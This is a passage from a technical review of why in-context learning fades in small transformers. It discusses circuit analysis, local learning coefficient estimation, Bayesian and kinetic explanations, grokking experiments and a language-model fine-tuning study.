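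The evidence for separate circuits is weakest near the threshold where 2-Gen begins to appear, which is the case that matters most for transience. Gibson and colleagues traced the memorising circuit in a network trained on 32 chains, too few for 2-Gen to form. At 64 and 128 chains, close to the threshold, the traced circuit no longer reproduced the network's behaviour well, and they had to add many more connections. Task-vector patching still worked there, so the general design still seems to apply, but the memorising circuit may be less separate in a network that has passed through 2-Gen.

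### Why the shared part differs

| Network | Part both solutions use | Part that changes in the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, two attention layers | Second layer: match and copy a label | First layer: from the previous token to the label itself |
| Markov chains, two layers with MLPs | First layer: attend to the previous state | Second layer: from matching to averaging |
| Item-label pairs, one attention layer and an MLP | Little, in the minimal model | Attention weakens as the MLP memorises |

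The tasks probably explain much of this. ICL and CIWL both choose a label from the context and copy it, so they can share the layer that does this. 2-Gen and 2-Mem both depend on which state followed which, so they can share the layer that pairs neighbouring states. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, every item arrives with its label attached, so there is no pairing step to share.

The usefulness of a hybrid strategy such as CIWL also depends on the number of labels. In the two-layer Omniglot task, CIWL is very useful because the context narrows 12,800 possible labels to two. In a task with only two possible labels and 100 items in the context, both labels almost always appear. Checking which labels are present would not rule either one out, so CIWL has no advantage over pure recall.

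Architecture may also contribute. The main Omniglot network has no MLPs, so its attention layers must store the associations. Singh and colleagues saw similar behaviour when they added MLPs, but they traced the circuits only in the network without them. Their two-layer network also needed learned position vectors for ICL to form. Tracing the Omniglot network with MLPs would show whether the second layer is still shared when the MLPs can also store the associations.

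### What these methods can miss

Two solutions can share part of a network without competing for capacity. The first-layer heads in the Omniglot network could have changed roles only because CIWL has a lower loss, even if the network had room for both solutions. That layer has eight heads, so some could in principle have kept attending to the previous token. A conflict is easier to see in the Markov network, which has one attention head per layer, because a single head can't concentrate on a few positions and average over all of them at once. Adding a second head there would remove that particular conflict.

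Ablating a trained network can also give a different result from ablating it throughout training. Singh and colleagues identified three first-layer heads that ICL depended on at its peak. Removing these heads from the trained checkpoints reduced ICL to chance. When the researchers retrained the network from the same starting weights with those heads switched off throughout, other heads took over, and ICL formed slightly later and faded a little more slowly.

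Compensation can happen without any retraining. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a similar network on a task that only ICL can solve. Removing any one second-layer head barely reduced accuracy. Even removing the strongest lowered it by only about one percentage point, to about 98 per cent, but the network also reached about 98 per cent with that head as the only active one in the second layer. An experimenter who relied on single ablations would have concluded that no head mattered. Switching off all the heads except one gives a better measure of what each can do, though it misses interactions. In the CIWL network, sharpening one head's attention helped when that head was the only one active but often hurt when all eight were active.

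Choosing heads and measuring their effect on the same inputs is another source of error, because some heads will look important by chance. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), which examines a temporary dip in accuracy during language-model training, avoids this by using different prompts for each step. The researchers screened heads on one set of prompts, ranked those that passed on another, and fixed the list before measuring the heads' effect on prompts whose names and sentence templates had not been used in the selection.

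### Freezing or duplicating the shared layer

No published study appears to have frozen either layer of the Omniglot network when ICL peaked and then continued training on the ordinary data. The runs with a fixed second layer used ICL-only data, so they tested how ICL forms but not why it fades.

Work on larger models shows how to set up such an experiment. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, found that temporarily changing the training objective improved a medical language model. Freezing the lowest eight of its 22 layers during that phase removed the benefit, while freezing seven middle layers preserved it. The second result is an important control because, without it, freezing any large part of the network might have explained the loss of the benefit. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026)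 compares fixed and trainable attention patterns by restarting both versions from the same checkpoint, with the same optimiser state and training data order.

For the Omniglot network, the experimenter would start several copies from the point where ICL peaks and measure ICL and CIWL separately as training continues. Freezing the second layer would test whether changes in the first layer alone can produce the switch from ICL to CIWL. Duplicating layers so that the two strategies no longer share them would test whether sharing causes ICL to fade.

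| Change at the peak of ICL | If both strategies last | If ICL still fades |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the second layer | The fade needs the second layer to change | The first layer can carry out the switch alone |
| Duplicate the second layer | The strategies were interfering there | The conflict is elsewhere, probably in the first layer |
| Duplicate both layers as separate branches | The fade depends on shared parts | CIWL can displace ICL without shared parts |
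| Add as many new heads without separating them | Extra room is enough to protect ICL | Extra room alone is not enough |

Averaging the outputs of the two branches preserves the network's behaviour at the moment of duplication. Exact copies would receive identical gradients and never diverge, so one branch needs a small random change to its weights. Both branches might still move to CIWL together, so a further run should freeze the first layer of one branch, to keep its previous-token heads fixed, and test whether CIWL develops at its usual speed in the other.

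To freeze a layer, the experimenter should skip its optimiser update entirely rather than set its gradients to zero. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients, so it would continue to move the layer's weights for a while after the gradients were zeroed.

A milder alternative would fix only where the first-layer heads attend and leave their other weights free. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes a suitable method, in which the model in training uses the attention patterns that a reference model produces on the same inputs. Using the Omniglot network at the peak of ICL as the reference would keep first-layer attention on the previous token. If CIWL still replaced ICL, the change in attention that Singh and colleagues observed would not be necessary for the switch.

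## Estimating the local learning coefficient across the switch

The Bayesian explanation predicts that, at intermediate task diversity, the transient solution has a higher loss and a lower local learning coefficient (LLC) than the solution that replaces it. Researchers can test this prediction without intervening in the network. The loss is easy to measure, but the LLC must be estimated, and the estimate depends on settings the experimenter chooses.

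### How quickly the good weights run out

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines the LLC using the region of weights around a minimum where the loss is within a small tolerance $\epsilon$ of its lowest value. The LLC describes how fast the volume of this region shrinks as $\epsilon$ shrinks.

In a network with a single weight $w$, a loss of $w^2$ stays below $\epsilon$ on an interval of length $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and a loss of $w^4$ does so on an interval of length $2\epsilon^{1/4}$.

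| Tolerance | Interval for $w^2$ | Interval for $w^4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

Each hundredfold cut in the tolerance shrinks the first interval tenfold and the second only about threefold. In general, leaving out a logarithmic factor that some minima have, the volume follows

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\,C},$$

where $C$ is the LLC. It is 1/2 for $w^2$, 1/4 for $w^4$ and 0 for a weight that has no effect on the loss. Separate terms add up, so a loss of $w_1^2 + w_2^4 + w_3^4$ has an LLC of 1. Steepness doesn't matter. A loss of $100w^2$ has an interval a tenth as long at every tolerance, but the exponent is still 1/2.

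The LLC measures how complex a solution is for a particular architecture, which may differ from how hard the function is to describe. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a one-weight model whose output is $w^8 f_1(x) + (1-w^8) f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ is the identity function and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The table has an LLC of 1/16, lower than the identity's 1/2. The LLC and the compressed file sizes that Wurgaft and colleagues use could therefore rank two solutions in opposite orders.

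### Sampling around a checkpoint

Computing this volume directly is impossible for a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead draw random weights near a checkpoint $w^*$, with a probability density proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-n\beta\,L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big),$$

and average how much the loss rises:

$$\hat C(w^*) = n\beta\,\big[\langle L_n(w)\rangle - L_n(w^*)\big].$$

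Here $L_n$ is the average loss on $n$ examples, $\beta$ is an inverse temperature and $\gamma$ is the localisation strength, which keeps the samples near the checkpoint. Without localisation, the loss averaged over the samples is $1/(2n\beta)$ when the loss is $w^2$ and $1/(4n\beta)$ when it is $w^4$, so the estimator gives the correct values of 1/2 and 1/4.

The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. Starting at $w^*$, it repeats the update

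$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{h}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w) + \gamma\,(w-w^*)\Big] + \text{noise},$$

where $L_m$ is the loss on a random batch, $h$ is the step size and the noise added to each weight has variance $h$. A sequence of such steps is a chain. The last column gives the settings that Carroll and colleagues used for their regression transformers.

| Setting | Risk if too small | Risk if too large | Value |
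|---|---|---|---|
| $n\beta$ | Samples spread over weights with a much higher loss | The gradient drowns out the noise | 30 |
| Localisation $\gamma$ | The chain escapes to a better solution | The pull hides the shape of the loss | 0.01 |
| Step size $h$ | The chain doesn't settle, so the estimate is too low | Numerical errors inflate the estimate | 0.00005 |
| Chain length | The estimate is too low | Wasted computing time, more chance of escape | 4,000 steps, of which the first 2,500 don't count |

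In theory, $n\beta$ should be $n/\log n$, which is about 72,000 for a million examples. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues found that such a high value forces very small steps, so they replaced $n$ with the batch size (*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, 2024). For a batch of 1,024, this gives about 148. A lower value makes the estimate coarser. At $n\beta = 30$, an LLC estimate of 30 means the loss rises by 1 on average, which is eight times the noise variance in the regression task. The theoretical LLC describes arbitrarily small rises in loss, so a coarse estimate may fail to distinguish solutions with similar losses.

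Localisation also affects what the estimator counts. For a loss of $aw^2$, the estimate is

$$\hat C = \frac{n\beta a}{2n\beta a+\gamma}.$$

With $n\beta = 30$, $\gamma = 60$ and $a = 1$, this gives 0.25 instead of 0.5, and a flatter direction would contribute less. The estimate therefore depends on steepness, even though the LLC doesn't. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) points out that the definition also requires a choice of neighbourhood size, because a region's coefficient is the lowest at any point within it.

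Exact values of the local learning coefficient are known for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps. Lau and colleagues' estimates closely matched these values in networks of up to 100 million parameters. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) used the same kind of network to choose sampler settings. No exact values are known for transformers, so a wrong estimate can go unnoticed.

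*From Global to Local* (2025) compares plain SGLD with a version that rescales gradients as Adam does. For attention heads at successive checkpoints, the rescaled sampler gave consistent curves over a wider range of step sizes. When the steps were too large, it returned NaNs, which made the failure obvious, while plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate estimates. Choosing settings still involves judgement. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), which samples weights in a similar way to estimate a related quantity, chooses them mainly by inspecting plots of the loss during sampling.

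### Loss and complexity after training

Carroll and colleagues tested the Bayesian prediction on their two-layer regression transformers, which have 2.65 million parameters. They calculated the losses of ridge and dMMSE from the exact formulas and compared them with the trained networks' losses. As expected, the gap between the two predictors shrank as task diversity rose, and each network's loss was close to that of the predictor it was near at the end of training.

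Ridge and dMMSE are formulas without weights, so they have no LLC. Carroll and colleagues therefore estimated the LLC of networks at the end of training, using those trained on few tasks as proxies for dMMSE and the network trained on unlimited tasks as a proxy for ridge. The LLC of the dMMSE proxies rose with task diversity and passed that of the ridge proxy around the diversity at which ridge began to appear as a transient solution, as the Bayesian explanation predicts. Three smaller architectures behaved similarly.

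Above 32 tasks, however, the memorising networks' LLC levelled off, although dMMSE has to store every additional task. Carroll and colleagues had not expected this plateau, and suggest that the networks may have approximated dMMSE incompletely. In the Markov task, Gibson and colleagues' networks memorised only some of the chains at high diversity. If regression networks do the same, the plateau reflects the complexity of memorising only some of the tasks, and the complexity of full dMMSE at these diversities remains unknown.

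The true LLC may also rise less steeply than it does in the plot. Carroll and colleagues used the same sampler settings for every network, and at the end of training the chains for the lowest task diversities had not settled. Unsettled chains usually give estimates that are too low. The ridge estimate comes from a network trained on different data, and the LLC depends on the data as well as on the weights.

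These measurements compare different networks after training. They show that the two solutions had roughly the expected complexities, but they don't show whether any one network became more complex when it switched away from the ridge solution.

### Estimates during a run

Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout training in an appendix. At some of the lower intermediate task diversities, it spiked around the step where the loss on new tasks was lowest, as we would expect if the network were moving from a simple solution to a complex one. At higher intermediate diversities, the spike was weaker or absent, even though these networks also moved away from the ridge solution. Their LLC still stayed above that of the network trained on unlimited tasks.

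A general fall in the LLC may have hidden the later spikes. Hoogland and colleagues had already seen such a fall in a smaller regression transformer with about 50,000 parameters, trained on unlimited tasks. Its LLC rose for about 40,000 steps while the network learned to use the context, then fell until about step 320,000. During the fall, many weights in the final normalisation layer, which rescales the residual stream, dropped to zero, and the network came to use only a few of the stream's dimensions for its prediction. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the fall, because many other weights no longer affected the output.

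This network had no fixed set of tasks to memorise, so it did not switch from ridge to dMMSE, but its LLC still changed greatly. An unlimited-task run is therefore an essential control. Because Carroll and colleagues' networks shared their starting weights, an experimenter could subtract the unlimited-task curve from every other curve at each training step. This would remove the collapse only if the collapse happened at the same time and to the same extent in both runs.

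A more basic objection is that the LLC is defined at a minimum, and a network mid-switch is not at one. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) likewise notes that it makes sense to treat the estimate as an approximation of the true LLC near a local minimum. Hoogland and colleagues reply that the formula gives a number for any weights, that earlier work obtained reliable results throughout training, and that their own estimates were stable when localisation was strong enough.

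Stability doesn't fully answer the objection, as a simple case shows. Suppose that the loss along one direction is quadratic and the checkpoint still has a loss of $r$ to remove there. If localisation is weak, the chain drifts to the minimum, and the estimate is

$$\hat C \approx \tfrac12 - n\beta\,r .$$

With $n\beta = 30$ and a remaining loss of $r = 0.01$, the estimated LLC is 0.2. Once training removes that loss, the estimate rises to 0.5, although the shape of the loss has not changed. A remaining loss of 0.1 summed over many directions could produce a spurious rise of 3.

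Stronger localisation reduces the drift. In Hoogland and colleagues' regression experiments, the localising pull removed about 1 per cent of a displacement at every step. With Carroll and colleagues' listed values, it removes only about 0.1 per cent over an entire chain, so the drift is limited mainly by the step size and chain length. Repeating the estimates at several values of $n\beta$ would help separate the spurious part from the true LLC, because only the spurious part grows in proportion to $n\beta$. Hoogland and colleagues also reused the same random noise at every checkpoint, which makes the LLC curve smoother but not more accurate. Repeating the estimates with different noise would show the actual uncertainty.

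### One component at a time

Hoogland and colleagues point to later work by George Wang and others that estimates the LLC of parts of a network. The sampler varies only the weights of one part, such as an attention head, and keeps all other weights at their checkpoint values. The estimate can also use a chosen type of data instead of the whole training distribution.

Estimating the local learning coefficient (LLC) for only some of a network's weights could be useful where researchers already know which part changes. In the two-layer Omniglot network, transplants between checkpoints traced the switch from in-context learning (ICL) to context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) to the first layer. If CIWL is the more complex use of that layer, the LLC of the first-layer heads should rise during the switch. In regression, estimates for attention heads alone would exclude the normalisation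 and output weights, where the collapse was strongest.

Component-wise LLCs can't replace the LLC of the whole network in the Bayesian formula, because they don't add up to it. If the loss is $(ab-1)^2$, each weight has an LLC of 1/2 when the other is fixed, but the pair has an LLC of 1/2 rather than 1, because $a$ can grow while $b$ shrinks without changing the loss. No one appears to have published component-wise LLCs for a network losing a transient solution.

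### Predicting the switch from measured gaps

Even a reliable rise in the LLC would fit several explanations. The kinetic explanation allows for a memorising circuit that is slow to learn and uses more weights. Regularisation also affects the LLC. Lau and colleagues found that image networks had a lower LLC when trained with stronger L2 regularisation, higher learning rates or smaller batches.

The underfitting explanation of Turnbull and Simon is also compatible with a rise in the LLC, since adding the higher-degree components of dMMSE might take more of the network's weights. In their networks with fixed random features, only the output layer learns, so the loss is quadratic in the trained weights and has the same curvature everywhere. All its minima then have the same LLC, yet these networks still pass through a transient solution. A difference in LLC between two minima therefore can't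 be necessary for transience in general.

A more specific test of the Bayesian explanation is to measure the loss and LLC gaps first, then use them to calculate when the switch should happen. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* does this for its tiny network with polygon-shaped solutions. The pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and an LLC of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and an LLC of 8.5. The hexagon fixes three more parameters, each of which adds 1/2 to the LLC.

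Given these values and the prior probability of each solution's weights, the predicted switch for a Bayesian learner is at 601 examples. In samples from the learner's posterior, the switch came between 600 and 700. Without the prior, the prediction would have been about 445, so the formula's smaller terms matter at this scale.

Gradient descent never moved from the pentagon to the hexagon in 400 runs, even though each run used 1,000 examples, enough for the Bayesian learner to prefer the hexagon. It did move through several polygons, with falling loss and rising estimated LLC. The researchers suggest that the pentagon and hexagon may be too far apart or separated by a barrier of high loss.

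No one appears to have made such a prediction for a transient solution in a transformer, but the regression results allow a rough check. Loss on new tasks was lowest at step 9,200 with 64 training tasks and at step 14,700 with 128. If the complexity gap stayed the same, as the plateau suggests, the formula implies that the loss gap shrank by about 35 per cent, whether training is measured in updates or sequences.

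The loss gap probably shrank much less. Doubling the number of tasks adds one bit to the information dMMSE needs from the context to identify the right task, and each example supplies about three bits. dMMSE therefore needs only a fraction of an extra example, and its advantage over ridge should be nearly as large as before. The simplest version of the formula seems to predict too short a delay unless the true complexity gap kept growing. This is only suggestive, because these steps give such a rough time for the switch. An experimenter could calculate the loss gap exactly and test the prediction at many task diversities. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, which uses file sizes instead of the LLC, would be a useful rival to test alongside it.

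### The ridge solution that stays

The Bayesian formula predicts that ridge will eventually fade at every finite task diversity, but ridge persisted in Carroll and colleagues' networks trained on 362 tasks or more. The switch could still have come with longer training.

The size of the loss gap limits this reply. With 512 tasks and six examples in context, ridge has no information about two of the eight directions, so its squared error is at least about 2, while dMMSE can usually identify the right task. This one prediction adds roughly 0.1 to the loss gap averaged over the 16 predictions in a sequence. For ridge to remain the preferred solution after 150,000 updates, the complexity gap would have to exceed about 1,260 if $n$ counts updates. If $n$ counts sequences, it would have to exceed about 800,000, and no solution in a network of this size can have an LLC above 1.3 million. Too little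 training is therefore a plausible reason only if $n$ counts something closer to updates than to sequences.

Another reply is that the formula compares the wrong solutions. If the network can't represent dMMSE accurately at high diversity, the real alternative to ridge may be a partial memoriser with a much smaller loss advantage. Measuring its loss and LLC would require a network that had reached it, which training first on fewer tasks and then adding more might produce.

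The LLC curves also partly support Carroll and colleagues' suggestion that the networks lose the ability to change. Near the task diversity at which ridge stops fading, loss on new tasks is lowest at roughly the time of the LLC drop seen in all their networks, which may also be when the internal weights collapse. An experimenter could test this by holding the normalisation weights at their starting values, which should prevent much of the collapse. If the network then left ridge at 362 or 512 tasks, the collapse had probably been keeping it there, and the persistence of ridge would count less against the Bayesian explanation.

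## Running the tests on grokking and on larger models

An explanation of why generalising solutions fade should also work when a memorising solution fades instead. Grokking is the best-studied case. In the standard experiment, a network learns addition modulo a prime such as 113, where 60 + 70 gives 17. The experimenter trains the network on a fixed part of the 12,769 possible sums and tests it on the rest. The network soon gets every training sum right but does no better than chance on the test sums until much later, when it becomes accurate on those too.

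Both solutions fit the training data almost perfectly, so a large gap in training loss can't drive this switch, though it may drive the one in regression. The change inside the network starts well before the change in behaviour. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, by Vikrant Varma and colleagues, describes a run that reached perfect training accuracy by step 200. By step 1,500 the generalising circuit contributed more than the memorising one to the correct logit, but test loss only began to fall at about step 3,500.

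### Efficiency and the amount of data

Varma and colleagues define a circuit's efficiency as the size of the logits it produces for a given weight norm. Suppose a circuit needs a squared norm of $qz^2$ to give the correct label a logit of $z$. With weight decay $\lambda$, training then minimises roughly

$$e^{-z} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,q z^2 .$$

A smaller $q$ gives a lower minimum for every positive $\lambda$. A generalising circuit needs the same $q$ however many sums it trains on, while a memorising circuit has to store each new sum, so its $q$ rises. The two values of $q$ are equal at a critical dataset size, above which training should favour the generalising circuit.

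To measure this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which the networks could only memorise, and others on datasets large enough that almost only generalising circuits remained. As the dataset grew, memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, but generalising networks didn't. A small simulation with two fixed lookup tables confirmed that greater efficiency alone doesn't delay generalisation. Test performance improved late only if the generalising table was both more efficient and slower to learn, and with equal learning speeds it improved without delay.

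They then tested what happens below and near the critical size.

| Experiment | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grokking | Far more sums than the critical size | Test accuracy rises late to 100% |
| Ungrokking | All 12,769 sums, then only 390 to 1,494 of them | Test accuracy falls, to near zero for the smallest subsets |
| Semi-grokking | 1,500 to 2,050 sums from the start | At least 6 of 200 runs end at middling accuracy |

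Ungrokking is the closest match to fading in-context learning (ICL), because a network switches from a general method to memorised answers that fit its training data no better. The experimenters only removed data, so conflicting new examples can't have caused the switch.

When the ungrokking runs were repeated at several strengths of weight decay $\lambda$, the curves of final accuracy against subset size almost coincided. Norm pressure predicts this, since $\lambda$ doesn't affect which $q$ is smaller. In regression, the solutions also differ in loss, so the strength of weight decay should matter. Raventós and colleagues found that it moved the task diversity threshold.

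The result is weaker evidence against the Bayesian explanation. Memorising also becomes simpler when there are fewer sums, so a Bayesian learner should favour memorisation below some dataset size, whatever the weight decay. Testing for ungrokking without weight decay would separate the explanations more clearly. A network that generalises already fits the smaller dataset, so the explanation based on explicit norm pressure predicts that it would not change without weight decay.

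The critical size also depends on the network's history. Networks trained from scratch on about 2,000 sums sometimes reached 70 per cent test accuracy, while networks that had already generalised kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification. In related runs on small datasets, networks that started from a generalising solution also ended with a lower training loss than those that started from random weights. Training from random weights had therefore not reached the best solution.

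Experiments that vary dataset size also need very long runs, because short runs can make the critical size look much larger than it is. *When Data Falls Short* places it at about 25 per cent of all sums, based on runs of up to 30,000 steps. In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026), all 16 networks trained on 25 per cent of the data memorised it, but none generalised in the time allowed. Yet one of Varma and colleagues' networks, trained on 12 per cent of the sums, reached full test accuracy after about 18 million passes through the data.

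### Early and late implicit biases

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proved that a sharp switch can occur in networks with large starting weights and small weight decay. The proof covers networks in which multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$, where $L$ is typically the number of layers. If a two-layer network starts with weights 100 times their normal size, its output is 10,000 times as sensitive to changes in the weights' direction. It can therefore fit the training data while its weights barely change direction. Its internal features stay almost as they were at the start, so the network behaves like kernel regression.

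Weight decay slowly removes this sensitivity. With $\alpha$ for the initial scale of the weights, their size falls as $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$ and reaches normal at

$$t \approx \frac{\log\alpha}{\lambda}.$$

At about this time, the network has to change its features to keep fitting the data, and it moves towards a solution that fits the data with small weights. With $\alpha = 100$ and $\lambda = 0.001$, the switch happens at about 4,600 units of time. The switch time scales with weight decay as it does in the simplest norm-pressure model.

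The mechanism can cause a switch to or from generalisation. Lyu and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier whose early bias favours many small coefficients and whose late bias favours a few large ones. When only three of 100,000 input components determined the label, the classifier grokked. When they generated the labels from a direction spread over many components, it first reached 100 per cent test accuracy and later fell to nearly 50 per cent, which they call "misgrokking". Weight decay ends this transient generalising solution without any attention heads or competing circuits.

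They also trained a two-layer network on modular addition without weight decay. It eventually generalised, but only gradually, as training time rose from $10^{100}$ to $10^{10{,}000}$ units. They could simulate such times only by raising the learning rate as the loss fell. Gradient descent's built-in bias toward small weights can therefore produce grokking, but far too slowly to explain the delays that experimenters usually see.

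Later theoretical work keeps the two phases and describes the second in more detail. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) shows that, in the limit of very weak weight decay, a network first fits its data and then, from about $t = 1/\lambda$, drifts through other solutions that fit equally well while its weight norm falls.

### Grokking without a falling norm

Other experiments show that a network can generalise without its weight norm falling. Kumar and colleagues argued in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) that large starting weights matter because they keep a network close to a linear model, and that the network can leave this state without weight decay. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites their modular addition network as a counterexample to norm-based accounts because its weight norm rose while it generalised.

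*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto et al., 2025) partly explains why so many earlier networks failed to grok without weight decay. As a network becomes more confident, rounding errors corrupt its cross-entropy loss, a problem the paper calls softmax collapse. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding $e^{-17}$ to 1 gives exactly 1, so once the correct logit exceeds every other by enough, the computed loss and its gradient with respect to that logit are both zero. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) calls this kind of rounding error "absorption" and distinguishes it from underflow, where a number is too small to store at all.

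When Prieto and colleagues replaced the softmax with a version that grows more slowly, networks grokked on the common test tasks without any regularisation. Weight decay may therefore have helped in earlier work partly by keeping the logits small enough for accurate arithmetic. Inaccurate arithmetic could also affect tests of transient ICL. If ICL persists in a long run with cross-entropy and no weight decay, the network may have stopped learning, so the run needs repeating at higher numerical precision.

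In *When Data Falls Short*, networks grokked without weight decay when they learned from the outputs of a teacher network that had already generalised. With ordinary labels and 30 per cent of the data, training with Adam and no weight decay produced no grokking in 15,000 steps. The teacher's outputs contain information about wrong answers that the labels lack, so the experiment changed the training signal as well as the weight decay, which limits what it shows about weight decay alone.

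In the most direct intervention on the weight norm, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026, *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*) trained a two-layer network without attention on addition modulo 59. Without intervention, the network generalised when its norm had fallen to about 55. They then let copies of the network memorise the data and rescaled all the weights after every training step from then on to hold the norm at a chosen value.

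| Held norm, relative to 55 | Median steps until the network generalised |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 |

The networks generalised at every norm in the table, so the switch does not require the norm to fall or to take one particular value. But over most of the range, raising the norm by 10 per cent roughly doubled the delay before the switch. Rescaling the weights once and then letting the norm change freely had little effect, because training soon restored the usual norm.

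This resembles the fixed-norm control proposed earlier for transient ICL. Truong and colleagues held only the total norm fixed, so an efficient circuit could still grow while an inefficient one shrank. A kinetic effect may also contribute, because a network with larger weights can give larger logits to its memorised answers, which leaves less error to train a generalising circuit. Truong and colleagues do not explain why the delay is exponential.

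Another objection is that the norm matters only through the effective learning rate, the size of each update relative to the weights. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that raising this rate could trigger grokking at chosen points in training. But the effective learning rate can't account for most of the delay in the table. From the lowest norm to the highest, the relative size of an update falls by about a third, while the delay grows nearly nineteenfold. Multiplying the learning rate by eight at the highest norm only cut the delay from 27,925 steps to 16,893.

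The result also depends on the architecture. Many transformers contain normalisation layers, which cancel much of the effect of larger weights before them. In a one-layer transformer with these layers, holding the norm of any one group of weights fixed changed the delay by at most about a factor of two. Without the normalisation layers, the exponential delay returned and was about twice as steep as in the first network. The total norm of a normalised transformer would therefore be a poor quantity to measure or control when studying transient ICL.

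In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), the norm was lower at generalisation than at memorisation in all 14 runs with a delay between the two, and runs whose norm fell faster generalised sooner. But *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) used a control with matched norms and concluded that a change in the network's internal representations, not its norm, immediately precedes generalisation. Together, these results suggest that the norm often sets the speed of grokking but isn't its only possible cause.

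Small samples have produced false findings in this field. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports experiments on a transformer with about 12,000 parameters. One apparent finding from single runs was that using a graphics processor suppressed grokking, but the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the comparison with several random starts.

### A switch towards lower complexity

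Grokking creates a problem for the Bayesian trade-off because the late solution seems to be the simpler one. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues measured a network's complexity by how far they could compress its weights while tolerating small errors. Complexity rose as the network memorised and fell as it generalised. Networks trained without regularisation never generalised, and their complexity stayed high.

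Let $u$ be the memorising solution and $v$ the generalising one, with equal losses. The two main terms of the free energy then give log-odds for $u$ of

$$\log\frac{p_n(u)}{p_n(v)} = -\big[C(u)-C(v)\big]\log n .$$

Since $u$ is more complex, this is negative for every $n$ above 1. The learner should therefore learn the generalising solution from the beginning and never pass through the memorising one.

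The repair that Carroll and colleagues suggest is to include the smaller terms. Suppose these add a constant $K$ to the free energy of each solution, and $K$ is larger for the generalising one because its region has little prior probability. The learner then prefers to memorise until

$$\log n = \frac{K(v)-K(u)}{C(u)-C(v)} .$$

With a complexity gap of 5, the switch comes at about 3,000 examples if the constants differ by 40, and at about 22,000 if they differ by 50. This sensitivity means the repair has little value unless someone measures the constants before looking at when the switch happens. The complexity gap in this formula also remains to be measured, because DeMoss and colleagues' compression measure isn't the local learning coefficient (LLC).

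Another difficulty for the Bayesian explanation is that networks still switch to the generalising solution when every update uses the entire training set, as in many grokking experiments. The number of distinct examples is fixed before training starts, so the result favours training time over the accumulation of evidence as the cause of the switch. These experiments are close to the fixed-dataset test proposed earlier for fading ICL, applied to a change towards generalisation. A Bayesian can still use dataset size to explain which solution the network ends up with, but needs an account of gradient descent to explain why it gets there late.

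The underfitting explanation is hard to apply to grokking for a different reason. In regression, ridge is a rough version of dMMSE and gives sensible answers to new tasks. A network that has memorised modular sums performs at chance on new ones, so it's hard to see its early solution as a rough version of the general method. Also, in Lyu and colleagues' theory, the early phase resembles kernel regression, and the switch happens when the features change. Turnbull and Simon's theory can't describe that change because it keeps the features fixed.

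A weaker version of the underfitting idea still holds, because the generalising circuit grows gradually while memorisation hides it. Some linear models also show a delayed jump in test accuracy. Lyu and colleagues point out that this can happen when an answer counts as correct only if its error falls below a small threshold, which makes steady improvement look like a sudden switch. Plotting test loss as well as accuracy would reveal such cases.

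### Evidence from language models

The theory of grokking may not carry over directly to language models. Varma and colleagues note that their explanation relies on two groups of circuits with nothing in between. Predicting text requires many circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and facts, which models learn at a wide range of speeds. No single circuit fits the training data, so comparing the circuits' efficiency at equal loss has no clear meaning.

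Bryan Chan and colleagues fine-tuned a real language model, the 1.8-billion-parameter Gemini Nano 1, on eight questions about where a person lives, half of them with invented names and cities. The model learned six of the eight answers. In a test like the Flip test, they then put a contradicting sentence before each question, saying that the person lived in the imaginary city of Kjheergg.

| Answer to the contradicting prompt | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
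|---|---|---|
| City in the context | 8 | 4 |
| Memorised city | 0 | 2 |
| Garbled name | 0 | 2 |

Fine-tuning also made the memorised city more likely in cases where the model still followed the context. For Liz, the probability of the memorised answer, London, rose about 600-fold but stayed below one in ten million. The results also depended on the wording, and the fine-tuned model almost always followed the context when the contradicting city was Toronto.

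This shows that stored facts can override the context in a real language model, but it isn't a transient solution in the sense used for the small networks, because the researchers changed the training data. The fine-tuning questions had no useful context, so the model had to memorise the answers. The garbled answers might reflect general damage from training on eight sentences. Asking about new people, for whom the model has no stored city, would show whether its ability to use the context had declined or was intact but overridden by stored facts.

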